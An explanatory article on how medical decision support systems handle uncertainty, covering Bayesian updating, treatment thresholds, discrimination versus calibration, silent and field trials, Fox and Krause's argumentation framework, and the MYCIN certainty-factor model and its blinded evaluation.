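# Reasoning under uncertainty in decision support: theoretical techniques and tests in practice

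## How decision support handles uncertainty, and how it can be tested

A decision support system is software that advises a person who remains responsible for the decision. Some systems suggest diagnoses to doctors or warn nurses that a patient may be getting worse. Others tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft, or give schools a list of pupils who may drop out. The facts are usually uncertain when the advice is needed. For example, a doctor can see that a patient has a fever but may not yet know the cause.

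A decision support system needs an inference method, a rule for combining evidence into degrees of belief, and a way to turn those beliefs into a recommendation. Both have a large mathematical literature. In 1991, John Fox and Paul Krause argued that the field had concentrated on theoretical techniques for evaluating and selecting options and neglected the rest of decision making. The mathematics is still the place to start, because it shows which properties of a system a designer can prove and which depend on facts that only testing can supply.

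### One patient and one alarm

In a hypothetical hospital ward, 2% of patients have a serious infection. Software reads each patient's temperature, pulse and laboratory results. It raises an alarm for 80% of the infected patients (its sensitivity) and 10% of the uninfected ones (its false-positive rate). If the alarm sounds for a patient, how likely is she to have the infection?

Out of 1,000 patients on this ward, 20 have the infection and 980 do not. The alarm sounds for 16 of the 20 and for 98 of the 980. That makes 114 alarms, 16 of them genuine, so the probability is 16/114, or about 14%. Bayes' theorem is the general form of this count:

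P(infection | alarm) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 0.14

The vertical bar means "given". The 2% is the prior probability, the right degree of belief before the alarm, and the 14% is the posterior.

The calculation is shorter in odds. Before the alarm, the odds of infection are 1 to 49. An infected patient is eight times as likely as an uninfected one to set off the alarm, so the alarm multiplies the odds by eight, giving 8 to 49, which is again a probability of 14%. When another finding comes in, such as a blood test result, the system can multiply the odds again. *Decoding uncertainty for clinical decision-making* (Tsaneva-Atanasova, Pederzanil and Laviola, 2025) gives this kind of updating with new test results as an example of what Bayesian methods do in a clinic.

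Multiplying in this way is correct only if the findings are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true condition is known, one finding gives no further information about another. Suppose a second monitor reads the same thermometer and the same pulse, and sounds exactly when the first one does. Its alarm adds no information, so the probability of infection is still 14%. A system that assumes conditional independence multiplies by eight a second time and calculates 57%. Real findings seldom duplicate each other exactly, but many overlap. Designers often accept the assumption because it saves so much work. Describing how 20 yes-or-no findings occur together in infected patients takes over a million probabilities without any assumptions, but only 20 with conditional independence.

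### From a probability to advice

To advise on treatment, the system needs both the probability of infection, here 14%, and the effects of treatment on infected and uninfected patients. Suppose that, compared with no treatment, treatment lowers an uninfected patient's well-being by 1 unit and raises an infected patient's by 9. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the probability of infection is p, the expected utility of treating is higher than that of not treating by 9p − (1 − p). At 14% the difference is about +0.4, so the system should advise treatment. The two options have equal expected utility at 10%.

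The physicians Pauker and Kassirer brought this treatment threshold into medicine in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it with B for the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H for the net harm of treating someone who does not:

threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

With B = 9 and H = 1 this is 10%. Experts often recommend the same threshold for choosing advanced over conservative surgery when using ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumor is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a cancer. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range of defensible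 thresholds, from 5% (19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three for every two). The range reflects different values, so more patient data would not narrow it. Thresholds differ even more between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023) points out that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

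Holtzman and Breese (1985), in *Exact Reasoning About Uncertainty*, used a theorem by the statistician Dennis Lindley to argue that software should maximize expected utility. The theorem shows that, under very weak assumptions, a system that represents uncertainty by something other than probabilities will, in some situations, recommend an action that is certain to leave the user worse off. This is a serious objection to non-probabilistic systems, but it rules out only one kind of incoherence. A system can pass Lindley's test with a badly wrong prior and utilities that no patient shares. Holtzman and Breese were aware of this gap. They thought that people most often get stuck in formulating a decision, not in solving it once they have a model, and they noted that decision makers also need to search for alternatives, which their paper did not address.

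Doctors have not used the threshold formula widely. Djulbegovic and colleagues attribute this partly to thresholds that look implausible compared with the ones doctors act on, and partly to misuse. The formula assumes that no further test is available and that the value of each outcome does not depend on the probability of disease. If the "disease" is the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot, the formula counts that event twice. For those cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues propose treating when the untreated risk of the event exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of events it prevents. If a blood thinner caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, and the patient considered a bleed and a clot equally bad, the threshold would be 2.5%.

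If the same alarm is used on a ward where the infection is half as common, 10 out of 1,000 patients have it and 990 do not. The alarm sounds for 8 of the infected patients and 99 of the others. The posterior is 8/107, or about 7.5%, which is below the threshold, so the software should now advise against treatment. Compared with treating nobody, treating everyone who set off the alarm gained 16 × 9 − 98 = 46 units on the first ward, but loses 27 on the second. The formula is still correct, but if nobody has changed the stored prior from 2% to 1%, the software will continue to report 14% and recommend treatment.

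A formal guarantee is a property that provably holds whenever stated assumptions hold. Bayes' theorem guarantees the posterior if the prior, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate are correct for the patients being assessed. Other guarantees concern properties such as coverage, the share of cases in which a set of possible answers contains the true one. In each case, someone has to check whether the assumptions currently hold on the ward where the system is used.

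### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Many systems produce a risk score for each patient instead of a plain alarm. Two properties of such a score, discrimination and calibration, are easy to confuse. Discrimination is how well the score ranks people who have the condition above people who do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a score is calibrated, about one in ten patients given a 10% risk has the condition.

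Suppose two scores sort the same 1,000 patients into the same three groups:

| Patients in group | Infected | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 8 | 1% | 2% |
| 150 | 12 | 8% | 16% |
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 90% |

Both scores have an AUC of 0.88 because they rank the patients identically. Score A is perfectly calibrated in each group, while score B implies 85 infections where there are 50. With the 10% threshold, score A leads to treatment for 50 patients, 30 of them infected, for a gain of 250 units. Score B leads to treatment for the middle group as well, which reduces the gain to 220. Underestimating risk can also lead to too little treatment. Van Calster and colleagues remark that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC, but would put even a woman at extremely high risk below the threshold for advanced surgery. Calibration is also not enough without discrimination.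 A score that gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 5% matches the overall frequency exactly but does not distinguish between patients.

The same thing happens with models in real use. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison of two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, on data from 2 million patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for preventive treatment and NICE Framingham 206. Choosing by AUC would therefore have nearly doubled the number of men treated. Yet studies of machine-learning models leave out calibration more often than any other measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk scores in heart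 surgery.

Calibration also comes in degrees. In the weakest form, the average stated risk matches the overall rate (in the example, 85 does not match 50). In a stricter form, the two match at each level of risk. In the strictest, they match for every possible combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues consider utopian. A calibrated score can therefore still be wrong about a recognizable kind of patient. Neither discrimination nor calibration takes account of the consequences of mistakes, so Van Calster and colleagues argue that a model that does well on both is not necessarily fit to aid decisions. They also ask for a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, which weighs correct treatments against needless ones much as the sums of 250 and 220 do.

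### The order of tests

Designers can examine a system in five ways, each of which brings it nearer to ordinary use.

| Test | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Does the property follow from the assumptions? | Whether the assumptions hold |
| Offline evaluation | Does the system do well on stored or invented cases? | Whether it does well on other people's cases |
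| External validation | Does it do well on stored data from another place or period? | Whether it works on live data |
| Silent running | Does it do well on live data while users cannot see its output? | What people would do with the output |
| Field test | What happens when users see the output and can act on it? | Whether the result holds elsewhere and later |

A proof covers the mathematics, but the program that runs on the ward may not match it. Tsaneva-Atanasova and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether the code solves the model's equations correctly, from validation, which checks whether the model's results match measurements. A model can pass both checks and still receive poor data, because a patient's blood pressure changes through the day, scales have limited precision, and records have gaps.

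Offline evaluation usually begins with data from the same population as the system's training cases. Developers set some of those cases aside, or split the data repeatedly, and test the system on the part not used for training. This catches overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its training data. It is a poor guide to performance at other hospitals, because the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients.

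External validation is offline evaluation on data from a place or period that played no part in building the system. ADNEX, built on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, did well on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, with an AUC of 0.91. A model of blocked coronary arteries did worse. It was built on data from patients at 18 European and American centers, 31% of whom had the disease. Van Calster and colleagues report that in Innsbruck, where 44% of patients had it, the model's risk estimates were too high and too extreme, although the higher prevalence might suggest they would be too low. Correcting the prior for local prevalence would have raised the estimates further, so even when two populations are known to differ, the model still needs testing in the second one.

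Stored data are also tidier than live data. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026), silent running can also show whether the inputs arrive reliably, how much is missing at the moment of prediction, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from Toronto that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. On held-back images it had an AUC of 0.90. The team then ran it on new patients from August to December 2020 without showing its predictions to the treating clinicians. The AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney.

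The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, so the researchers gave the model age and side as extra inputs. That raised the AUC to 0.51. The file format caused most of the problem, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85, and after retraining it was 0.91 on a further 711 kidneys. No test on images in the original format could have exposed the fault. It harmed nobody because the clinicians never saw the model's output.

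*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025 but no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most reported AUC and similar technical measures. Far fewer checked the outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients at the site. Even with better guidelines, silent trials could not directly show how a system affects its users, because the people whose decisions it should improve do not see its advice. For instance, *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) observes that such trials cannot directly establish that a system reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time.

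### What a field test can measure

A field test evaluates a system while real users see its output and can act on it in their ordinary work. It can measure use, changed decisions, changed outcomes and burdens. Use is whether people look at the advice, such as whether a nurse opens an alarm or dismisses it unread. Changed decisions are treatments that doctors give, withhold or bring forward because of the advice. Changed outcomes are the resulting effects on patients, such as deaths or days in hospital. Burdens include money spent, staff time and the harm of needless treatment.

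Success on one of these does not guarantee success on the next. Staff may open every alarm but do nothing differently because they had already spotted the infection. They may treat patients earlier without saving more of them, if the treatment works just as well a few hours later. *AI as an intervention* (2025) therefore starts from patient outcomes and works backward to how developers should build and test a system. Outcomes are the hardest of the four to attribute to the system because patients get better or worse for many reasons. How well a field test can isolate the system's effect depends on the test's design.

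In the first ward, the alarm's value depends on what doctors would have done without it. The gain of 46 units assumed that nobody would get treatment without the alarm. But doctors might already treat 12 of the 16 infected patients whom the alarm picks out, and none of the uninfected ones, based on what they see at the bedside. The alarm could then add only 4 needed treatments, worth 36 units. If the doctors also followed it for the 98 uninfected patients, the ward would end up 62 units worse off than with no software. The alarm's advice could change treatment only for the 102 patients the doctors had not already chosen to treat. Their probability of infection is 4 in 102, or about 4%, which is well under the threshold, even though the software's 14% is correct for all patients who set off the alarm.

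## Fox and Krause's argument of 1991

Before the software on the example ward calculated anything, people had already chosen to look for infection, picked the measurements to take, and reduced the options to treating or not treating. John Fox and Paul Krause, of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, thought that these earlier steps mattered more in practice than precision in the calculation. They argued this in a conference paper, *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems* (1991), and at greater length in *Qualitative frameworks for decision support* (1992).

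### The argument step by step

Fox and Krause start from a dictionary definition of a decision as settling a question or making up one's mind. This takes more than weighing answers and choosing one. A person also has to notice that there is a question, find possible answers, seek information that bears on them, and often explain the choice to somebody else.

Fox and Krause say that decision theory covers only part of making a decision. They quote Lindley's instructions for maximizing expected utility, which apply only after somebody has listed the uncertainties and the actions. Expert systems, programs that reason with rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, attempted some of the other steps. But their designers had no general theory of what a decision is, so they had no clear way to judge whether a program was sound or to predict how it would behave in bad conditions.

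Fox and Krause then reviewed the history of the field. Decision theorists had criticized the expert systems of the 1970s as ad hoc, and the systems' handling of uncertainty was especially weak. A program that updated its beliefs one rule at a time had to make severe assumptions about the independence of its evidence, and dropping those assumptions everywhere could make the calculation too large to run. Researchers responded with better numerical methods, including graphs that record which findings depend on which. Fox and Krause accepted that the graphs were an advance, but objected that work on the "evaluation and selection of decision options" had distracted researchers from giving the other activities a formal basis. Their objection covered logical techniques as well as numerical ones, so it would have applied to a new logic for weighing options as much as to a new use of Bayes' theorem.

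They also argued that precise numbers are hard to obtain and often bring little benefit. Medical reference books tend to call a symptom "common" or "typical" without giving a frequency. Collecting the frequencies can take years, because researchers have to wait for enough patients with the rare conditions, and figures from one clinic may not hold in another. Utilities are even harder to estimate. A drug may be painless, cheap and easy to take at home, while surgery has a higher success rate but may harm the patient's later quality of life. Fox and Krause doubted that anyone could measure all these factors on one scale without controversy.

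Fox and Krause concluded that the field needed a theory of the whole decision process, and they proposed one based on explicit arguments for and against each option. The need for such a theory does not depend on their claim about numbers, because even if small errors in a probability ruined every diagnosis, there would still be no theory of how to find options. The claim matters to their proposal, because a system that reasons without numbers is attractive only if it loses little accuracy.

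Fox and Krause's explanation for the neglect was that designers of decision aids could rely on knowledgeable users to supervise the process and supply whatever the software left out. The paper's title mentions autonomous systems because they have no such user and must recognize for themselves that a decision is needed. One of its examples is HOMER, a simulated submersible that sets out to collect a package from a pier, finds a large ship in its way and has to make a new plan. The omission does less harm in decision support because a user can still fill the gaps, though only those the user notices.

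### How much the numbers matter

The main evidence on precision is an experiment that Fox published in 1980 with D. C. Barber and K. D. Bardhan. It compared two diagnostic programs, using records of some 400 patients who each had a reliable diagnosis of one of five gastrointestinal conditions. One program used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each condition from how often each symptom occurred with each disease in the records. The other used plain rules with no numbers attached, such as "if the patient is elderly and has lost weight, then maybe cancer". It added up the arguments for and against each condition and chose the one with the highest ratio of pros to cons. Both programs were right about 70% of the time, but the rule-based program needed only half of the available symptom data.

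This is good but limited evidence that crude rules can compete with a simple Bayesian program. If the researchers tested each program on all 400 patients, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of 4 or 5 percentage points, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. Fox and Krause remark that diagnosis from a patient's history alone is often much less accurate than 70%, because the symptoms leave so much uncertain. With data that weak, two quite different methods may both reach the highest accuracy the symptoms allow. Overall accuracy also gives missing a cancer the same weight as confusing two kinds of ulcer.

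The mistakes matter more in the other study the paper relies on, T. Chard's 1991 computer simulation. Chard compared a purely symbolic system with a probabilistic one at gynecological diagnosis. The two behaved differently only when the patient had an uncommon condition, with a prior probability of 3% or less. Chard concluded that a symbolic system would be at no disadvantage if it could be made to pick up the less common conditions.

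That condition is hard to meet. The infection on the example ward, at 2%, would fall in the range where Chard's two methods differed. A program that missed all 20 infected patients there would still be 98% accurate, because it would be right about the other 980. Numerical methods also have the most trouble with rare diseases, because the frequencies take so long to collect. Chard's result therefore shows where the prior makes a difference, but not that a hospital could easily obtain a reliable one.

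Other studies support the view that rough numbers are often enough. Fox and Krause cite M. O'Neil and A. Glowinski, who in 1990 found that a simple unweighted rule classified patients as having had a heart attack or not as well as an exact probabilistic calculation did. Fox and Parsons (1998), in *Arguing about beliefs and actions*, add a 1996 study by Malcolm Pradhan and colleagues, which they consider the most definitive. By their summary, getting the qualitative structure of a decision right affects its quality much more than the precision of the probabilities does. However, Pradhan's team was testing belief networks, which are probabilistic models, so a designer could take the result as a reason to use approximate numbers in such a network rather than give up numbers altogether.

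### Reasoning with arguments

Fox and Krause called their alternative argumentation. An argument in their sense has three parts:

(P, S, G)

P is a proposition, such as "the patient has cancer". S is a qualifier that indicates how the argument bears on P. G is the grounds, which are the facts the argument starts from and the theory that connects them to P. In the cancer example, the facts are that the patient is elderly and has lost weight, and the theory is the medical knowledge that cancer often appears this way. Two arguments for the same proposition are distinct if their qualifiers or grounds differ.

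In the simplest version there are four qualifiers. An argument can support a proposition, oppose it, confirm it or eliminate it. Fox and Krause then define four classes of belief:

- A proposition is **conceivable** if no argument eliminates it.
- It is **possible** if it is conceivable and at least one argument supports it.
- It is **plausible** if it is possible and no argument opposes it.
- It is **confirmed** if it is conceivable and at least one argument confirms it.

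These classes apply to a worked case in the 1992 paper. Fred Smith, a young man, has stomach pain after meals and has lost weight. The program finds two possible explanations, gastric cancer and gastric ulcer, so it has a decision to make. It uses general knowledge of diagnosis to identify information that could distinguish the two diseases, namely Fred's age, his appetite and an endoscopy, an examination of the stomach with a camera. His youth counts against both diseases but suggests a new candidate, duodenal ulcer, which is more common in young patients. His normal appetite counts against cancer. The program orders the endoscopy. A few days later the results are completely negative, so it concludes that there is no organic disease and prescribes antacids.

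| Finding | Gastric cancer | Gastric ulcer | Duodenal ulcer | No organic disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and weight loss | Plausible | Plausible | Conceivable | Conceivable |
| Young | Possible | Possible | Plausible | Conceivable |
| Normal appetite | Possible | Possible | Plausible | Conceivable |
| Negative endoscopy | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Confirmed |

The case shows what Fox and Krause wanted from a theory. The program detects that a decision is needed, adds an option along the way, selects which information to collect, and stops when it has an answer. It can list the reasons for each step. All of this depends on what its designers put in the knowledge base. For example, it can propose duodenal ulcer only if something there links that disease to Fred's symptoms or age.

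The classes are also coarse. Fred's normal appetite is a second argument against cancer, but it leaves cancer in the same class. The program gives the endoscopy too much weight, because it treats the examination as infallible. If cancer had a probability of 10% beforehand, and endoscopy missed one cancer in twenty but never raised a false alarm, Bayes' theorem would give a probability of about 0.6% after a clear endoscopy. Even with a probability that low, a doctor might want to see Fred again if he kept losing weight.

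A later paper, *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning* (Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson, 1993), describes how a program can withdraw such a conclusion. One argument can rebut another by attacking its conclusion, or discount it by attacking something in its grounds. For instance, evidence that the camera never reached part of Fred's stomach would discount the argument from the negative result. The program could then set that argument aside and reconsider the diseases it had ruled out. It can do this only because it has kept the grounds of every argument, whereas a program that stored only a final probability would have no individual arguments to set aside.

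### The probabilists' reply

Decision analysts did not accept that their theory applied only after someone had laid out the options. Six years before Fox and Krause's paper, Holtzman and Breese had called formulation the usual obstacle, and they used influence diagrams to help with it. An influence diagram is a graph whose nodes stand for the available choices, the uncertain facts and the decision maker's preferences. An arrow from a fact to a choice means that the decision maker will know the fact when choosing. An arrow between two uncertain facts means that one may depend on the other. Their experimental system, RACHEL, helped infertile couples choose a treatment. It first asked a couple about their preferences, then built a diagram for them from stored fragments, solved it for the best option, and let them change the model and solve it again.

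Decision analysis also has an exact method for deciding whether to seek more information. On the first example ward, treating all 114 patients who set off the alarm gained 46 units. With a perfect test for the infection, doctors could treat only the 16 infected patients, for a gain of 144. The test is therefore worth up to 98 units, or about 0.86 per patient, and if the delay and discomfort it causes outweigh that benefit, the doctors should treat without it. Information that could not change the treatment is worth nothing. Fox and Krause reach this last conclusion differently, by pointing out that a doctor need not distinguish a duodenal from a gastric ulcer if the same drugs cure both.

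The calculation handles the seeking of information better than some of the rules Fox and Krause suggest. One rule is to act on the leading diagnosis only if no further information could change the ranking, which would keep doctors testing long after the tests had stopped being worth their cost. Fox and Parsons later proposed also weighing the cost of waiting against the cost of searching, which brings argumentation much closer to decision analysis. Fox and Krause therefore overstated their case about seeking information. Their case about finding options was stronger, because no calculation on an influence diagram will add a treatment that nobody has put into it.

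The probabilists also objected that counting arguments is incoherent, because the program's answer can depend on how the designer wrote the rules. "Elderly and has lost weight" is one argument for cancer if it is a single rule and two if the designer splits it, although the patient is the same. The duplicate monitor on the example ward led to the same kind of double counting. Putting numbers on the arguments does not remove the problem. In an example from Fox and colleagues, two arguments for cancer have confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, and the program combines them as 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.85. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this formula treats the two symptoms as independent.

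Fox and his colleagues took the objection seriously and looked for formal guarantees. Fox and Parsons describe a version of argumentation in which a plus sign means that an argument raises the probability of a proposition and a minus sign means that it lowers it. They report proofs that this system draws all the correct conclusions and no incorrect ones. But when some arguments have a plus and others a minus, the only correct conclusion is a question mark. Fred's symptoms raise the probability of a gastric ulcer and his youth lowers it, so the system cannot determine whether the probability has risen or fallen overall. Counting the arguments gives an answer if we also assume that they are all equally strong. Fox and Parsons said in 1998 that they had no formal guarantees yet for arguments about values and expected values, which a system needs before it can recommend an action.

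Terms like "possible" are also hard to use in practice when a decision depends on a threshold. Doctors who would operate at a 10% risk of cancer need to know whether a patient's risk is above or below 10%, but "possible" covers both 2% and 40%. If the software does not give a number, the doctor has to guess one.

### Who asked for field tests

Fox and Krause's 1991 paper gives only slight support to the view that designers should test decision support in use. They say that work like theirs should take place "in the context of applications", and that two medical systems under development in their laboratory helped them develop and evaluate their ideas. These were the Oxford System of Medicine, for general practice, and BOSS, a version of it for cancer. But a laboratory can build an application without a doctor ever using it on a patient. Fox and Krause report no field test of either system,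 and the comparisons they rely on are all offline.

In 1992 Fox and Krause came close to the opposite view. They considered the suggestion that a system needs no theory if trials show that it improves results or saves resources. They replied that such demonstrations are notoriously difficult to obtain in medicine, so designers need reasons in advance to trust the way a system makes decisions. The difficulty was real, but tests are still needed because reasons given in advance rest on assumptions about patients and users that a theory cannot check by itself.

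Charles Kalme had argued for field tests in an early workshop paper, *Decision Under Uncertainty in Diagnosis* (1986), which described software for diagnosing faults from symptoms. Kalme preferred to start with Bayesian methods, but would accept any well-developed model of uncertainty, including fuzzy logic, and let "tests in the field" determine which one suited a given application. Problems seldom fit any theory's assumptions exactly, Kalme argued, and even when they do, a shortage of data or computing power usually forces the designer to approximate, so the theory's guarantees no longer determine which model is best. Kalme did not report such a test. David Heckerman's comparison of inference methods, which Fox and Krause cite, relied on expert judgment, not on results in a clinic.

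These two claims are independent. A researcher could study how people find options entirely in the laboratory, or run a field test that only compares two formulas for weighing evidence. The claims overlap where results depend on the doctor. Tests on stored cases alone cannot show whether software helps a doctor notice a question or gives explanations the doctor can use.

### The programme's own record

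CAPSULE used argumentation to advise general practitioners on which drug to prescribe. For each suitable drug it listed the arguments for and against, subtracted the number against from the number for, and ranked the drugs by the result. Fox and Parsons show its advice for a patient with mild osteoarthritis and a history of asthma. There were four arguments for the painkiller naproxen: it was a generic drug, the standard British formulary recommended it, it had worked for this patient before, and the patient preferred it. The one argument against it was that patients with chronic airways obstruction should take it with caution. Naproxen's score was therefore 3.

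The score gives a safety warning for an asthmatic patient the same weight as the fact that a drug is unbranded. To calculate expected utility, the designers would at least have had to state how bad an asthma attack would be. But the doctor can read the warning on the screen and overrule the ranking, which would be much harder with only a number.

R. T. Walton, Fox and colleagues tested CAPSULE in a study published in 1997. They asked 42 general practitioners to prescribe for 36 simulated patients based on real cases. The doctors worked with three levels of help: an alphabetical list of drugs, a list of the drugs CAPSULE preferred, and the preferred drugs with the arguments for and against them. The doctors' agreement with a panel of experts rose from 25% at the lowest level to 42% at the highest. They passed over a cheaper, equally effective drug in 50% of prescriptions at the lowest level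 and 35% at the highest. Their average score for closeness to the experts' choices rose from 6 to 6.7 out of 8.

The advice changed doctors' choices, mostly for the better by the panel's standard, though even with full support they disagreed with the experts more often than not. Fox and Parsons took the result as a sign that this kind of support is extremely useful and that counting arguments is effective. The study supports the first conclusion better than the second, because it did not compare CAPSULE's ranking with one produced by a probabilistic method. The published figures also don't show what the explanations contributed, because that would require comparing the top two levels of help, and Fox and Parsons give figures only for the lowest and highest levels. Although real doctors took part, the evaluation was offline. Nobody took the drugs, and the doctors did not have to use the software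 during a short appointment with a patient.

Fox's laboratory later moved into cancer care. In *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006) tested software for assessing suspected breast cancer. The 24 clinicians, from British hospitals, each worked both with and without it. Without the software they departed from the guidelines 60 times out of a possible 120, and with it 16 times. The effect is much larger than CAPSULE's, but the measure is different. Because the software contained the guidelines and the experiment measured whether clinicians followed them, the result cannot show whether the guidelines were right for the patients.

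With MATE, the work reached hospital meetings. In many hospitals, surgeons, oncologists and other specialists meet to agree on each cancer patient's treatment, often with too much on the agenda. *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* (2011), a review Fox co-wrote, explains that software in these meetings can check a patient's data against national guidelines, offer prompts and suggestions, and link each one to its evidence. MATE did this for breast cancer at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and also checked whether patients might be eligible for clinical trials.

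Patkar, Acosta and colleagues (2012), in *Using computerised decision support to improve compliance of cancer multidisciplinary meetings*, reported that MATE identified 61% more potential trial candidates than the team did. Of all the results from Fox's group, this one bears most directly on the argument of 1991. A clinical trial is an option, and a team cannot weigh it without realizing that the patient could join one. Better probabilities for the treatments already under discussion would not have helped. The figure does not show how many of these patients joined a trial, since some will turn out to be ineligible or will decline to take part. To find out whether MATE improved care, researchers would need to compare patients whose teams had its advice with similar patients whose teams did not.

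Using MATE also took staff time. According to *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (2023), a systematic review of such software for cancer, a physician had to enter each patient's data into MATE by hand.

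## MYCIN and Pathfinder: inference methods judged by experts

Much of the evidence on whether the choice of inference method matters comes from two medical programs developed at Stanford. MYCIN, from the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Pathfinder, from the 1980s, helped pathologists identify lymph node diseases from tissue viewed under a microscope. Their developers tested them more rigorously than was usual at the time, with medical experts as judges.

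### Certainty factors

MYCIN stored its medical knowledge in about 500 rules. Under a typical rule, if a blood culture contains rod-shaped, Gram-negative bacteria and the patient has serious burns, there is weak evidence (0.4) that the bacterium is *Pseudomonas*. The number is a certainty factor, which lies between −1 and 1 and measures how far the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion.

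Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed certainty factors because they doubted that they could use Bayes' theorem. They lacked the data to estimate thousands of probabilities, and conditional independence seemed unrealistic. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as

x + y − xy

so 0.4 and 0.6 gave 0.76. (Fox and his colleagues later used the same formula for their two arguments for cancer.) Where the conclusion of one rule was the evidence for another, MYCIN multiplied the factors. It treated a conclusion with a factor of 0.2 or less as unknown.

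At first, MYCIN added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the total against from the total in favor. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* (1984), a chapter by the MYCIN team, explains why this failed. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total in favor to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of 0.8 then cut the result to 0.199, just below the threshold. Around 1977, the team began dividing the difference by one minus the smaller total, which gives 0.99 in the same case. They had no proof that the new formula was right, but its answers looked more sensible.

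The factors also mixed belief with the harm a mistake could do. The team gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. This may have improved the prescriptions, but it meant nobody could check the factors against observed frequencies, as one can with probabilities.

Shortliffe and Buchanan had presented their method as an alternative to probability. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that a substantial part of it was probability theory with independence assumed. The rest could rank hypotheses in the wrong order. If evidence raises the probability of one condition from 80% to 90% and of another from 20% to 80%, their certainty factors by Adams's calculation are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable condition ranks higher. A certainty factor measures the change in belief, but the choice of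 treatment depends on the condition's current probability.

*The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 1992) gives an exact conversion from likelihood ratios to certainty factors. If a finding is λ times as likely with a condition as without it, and λ is at least 1, its certainty factor is 1 − 1/λ. On the example ward, infected patients were eight times as likely to set off the alarm, so the alarm's factor is 0.875. Two such alarms combine to 0.984, or 1 − 1/64, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by 64, as Bayes' theorem would. MYCIN's formula therefore requires the same assumption of conditional independence as multiplying the odds, and it double-counts a duplicate monitor in the same way.

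Chains of rules cause a different kind of error. In Heckerman's example, neighbors telephone Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing, which makes a burglary more likely. Then the radio reports an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. Holmes should now be surer that the alarm rang but consider a burglary less likely. A program with the rule "if alarm, then burglary" instead rates a burglary as more likely, because the earthquake report raises its belief in the alarm and the rule then raises its belief in a burglary.

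### The blinded test of MYCIN

By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases through MYCIN and was impressed by its advice, but wanted better evidence than its own impressions. *The Problem of Evaluation* (1984), another chapter by the team, describes two early studies in which specialists reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients with blood infections. Approval was about 75% both times. The researchers had hoped for 90%, but did not know how much approval a human specialist's advice would get. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and some seemed to hold it to a stricter standard.

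The team used expert opinion as the standard because outcomes could mislead. Patients sometimes die despite the best treatment or recover despite the wrong one, and a laboratory may find a rare bacterium that no specialist would have suspected.

In the third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared MYCIN's prescriptions with human ones without revealing which were the program's. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital. The researchers collected ten prescriptions for each case. One was MYCIN's, and one was the treatment the patient had received. The other eight came from five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, who worked from the same written summaries as MYCIN.

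Eight specialists from other institutions wrote down their own choice for each case, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that a computer had taken part.

| Prescriber | "Equivalent" or "acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable pathogen |
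|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

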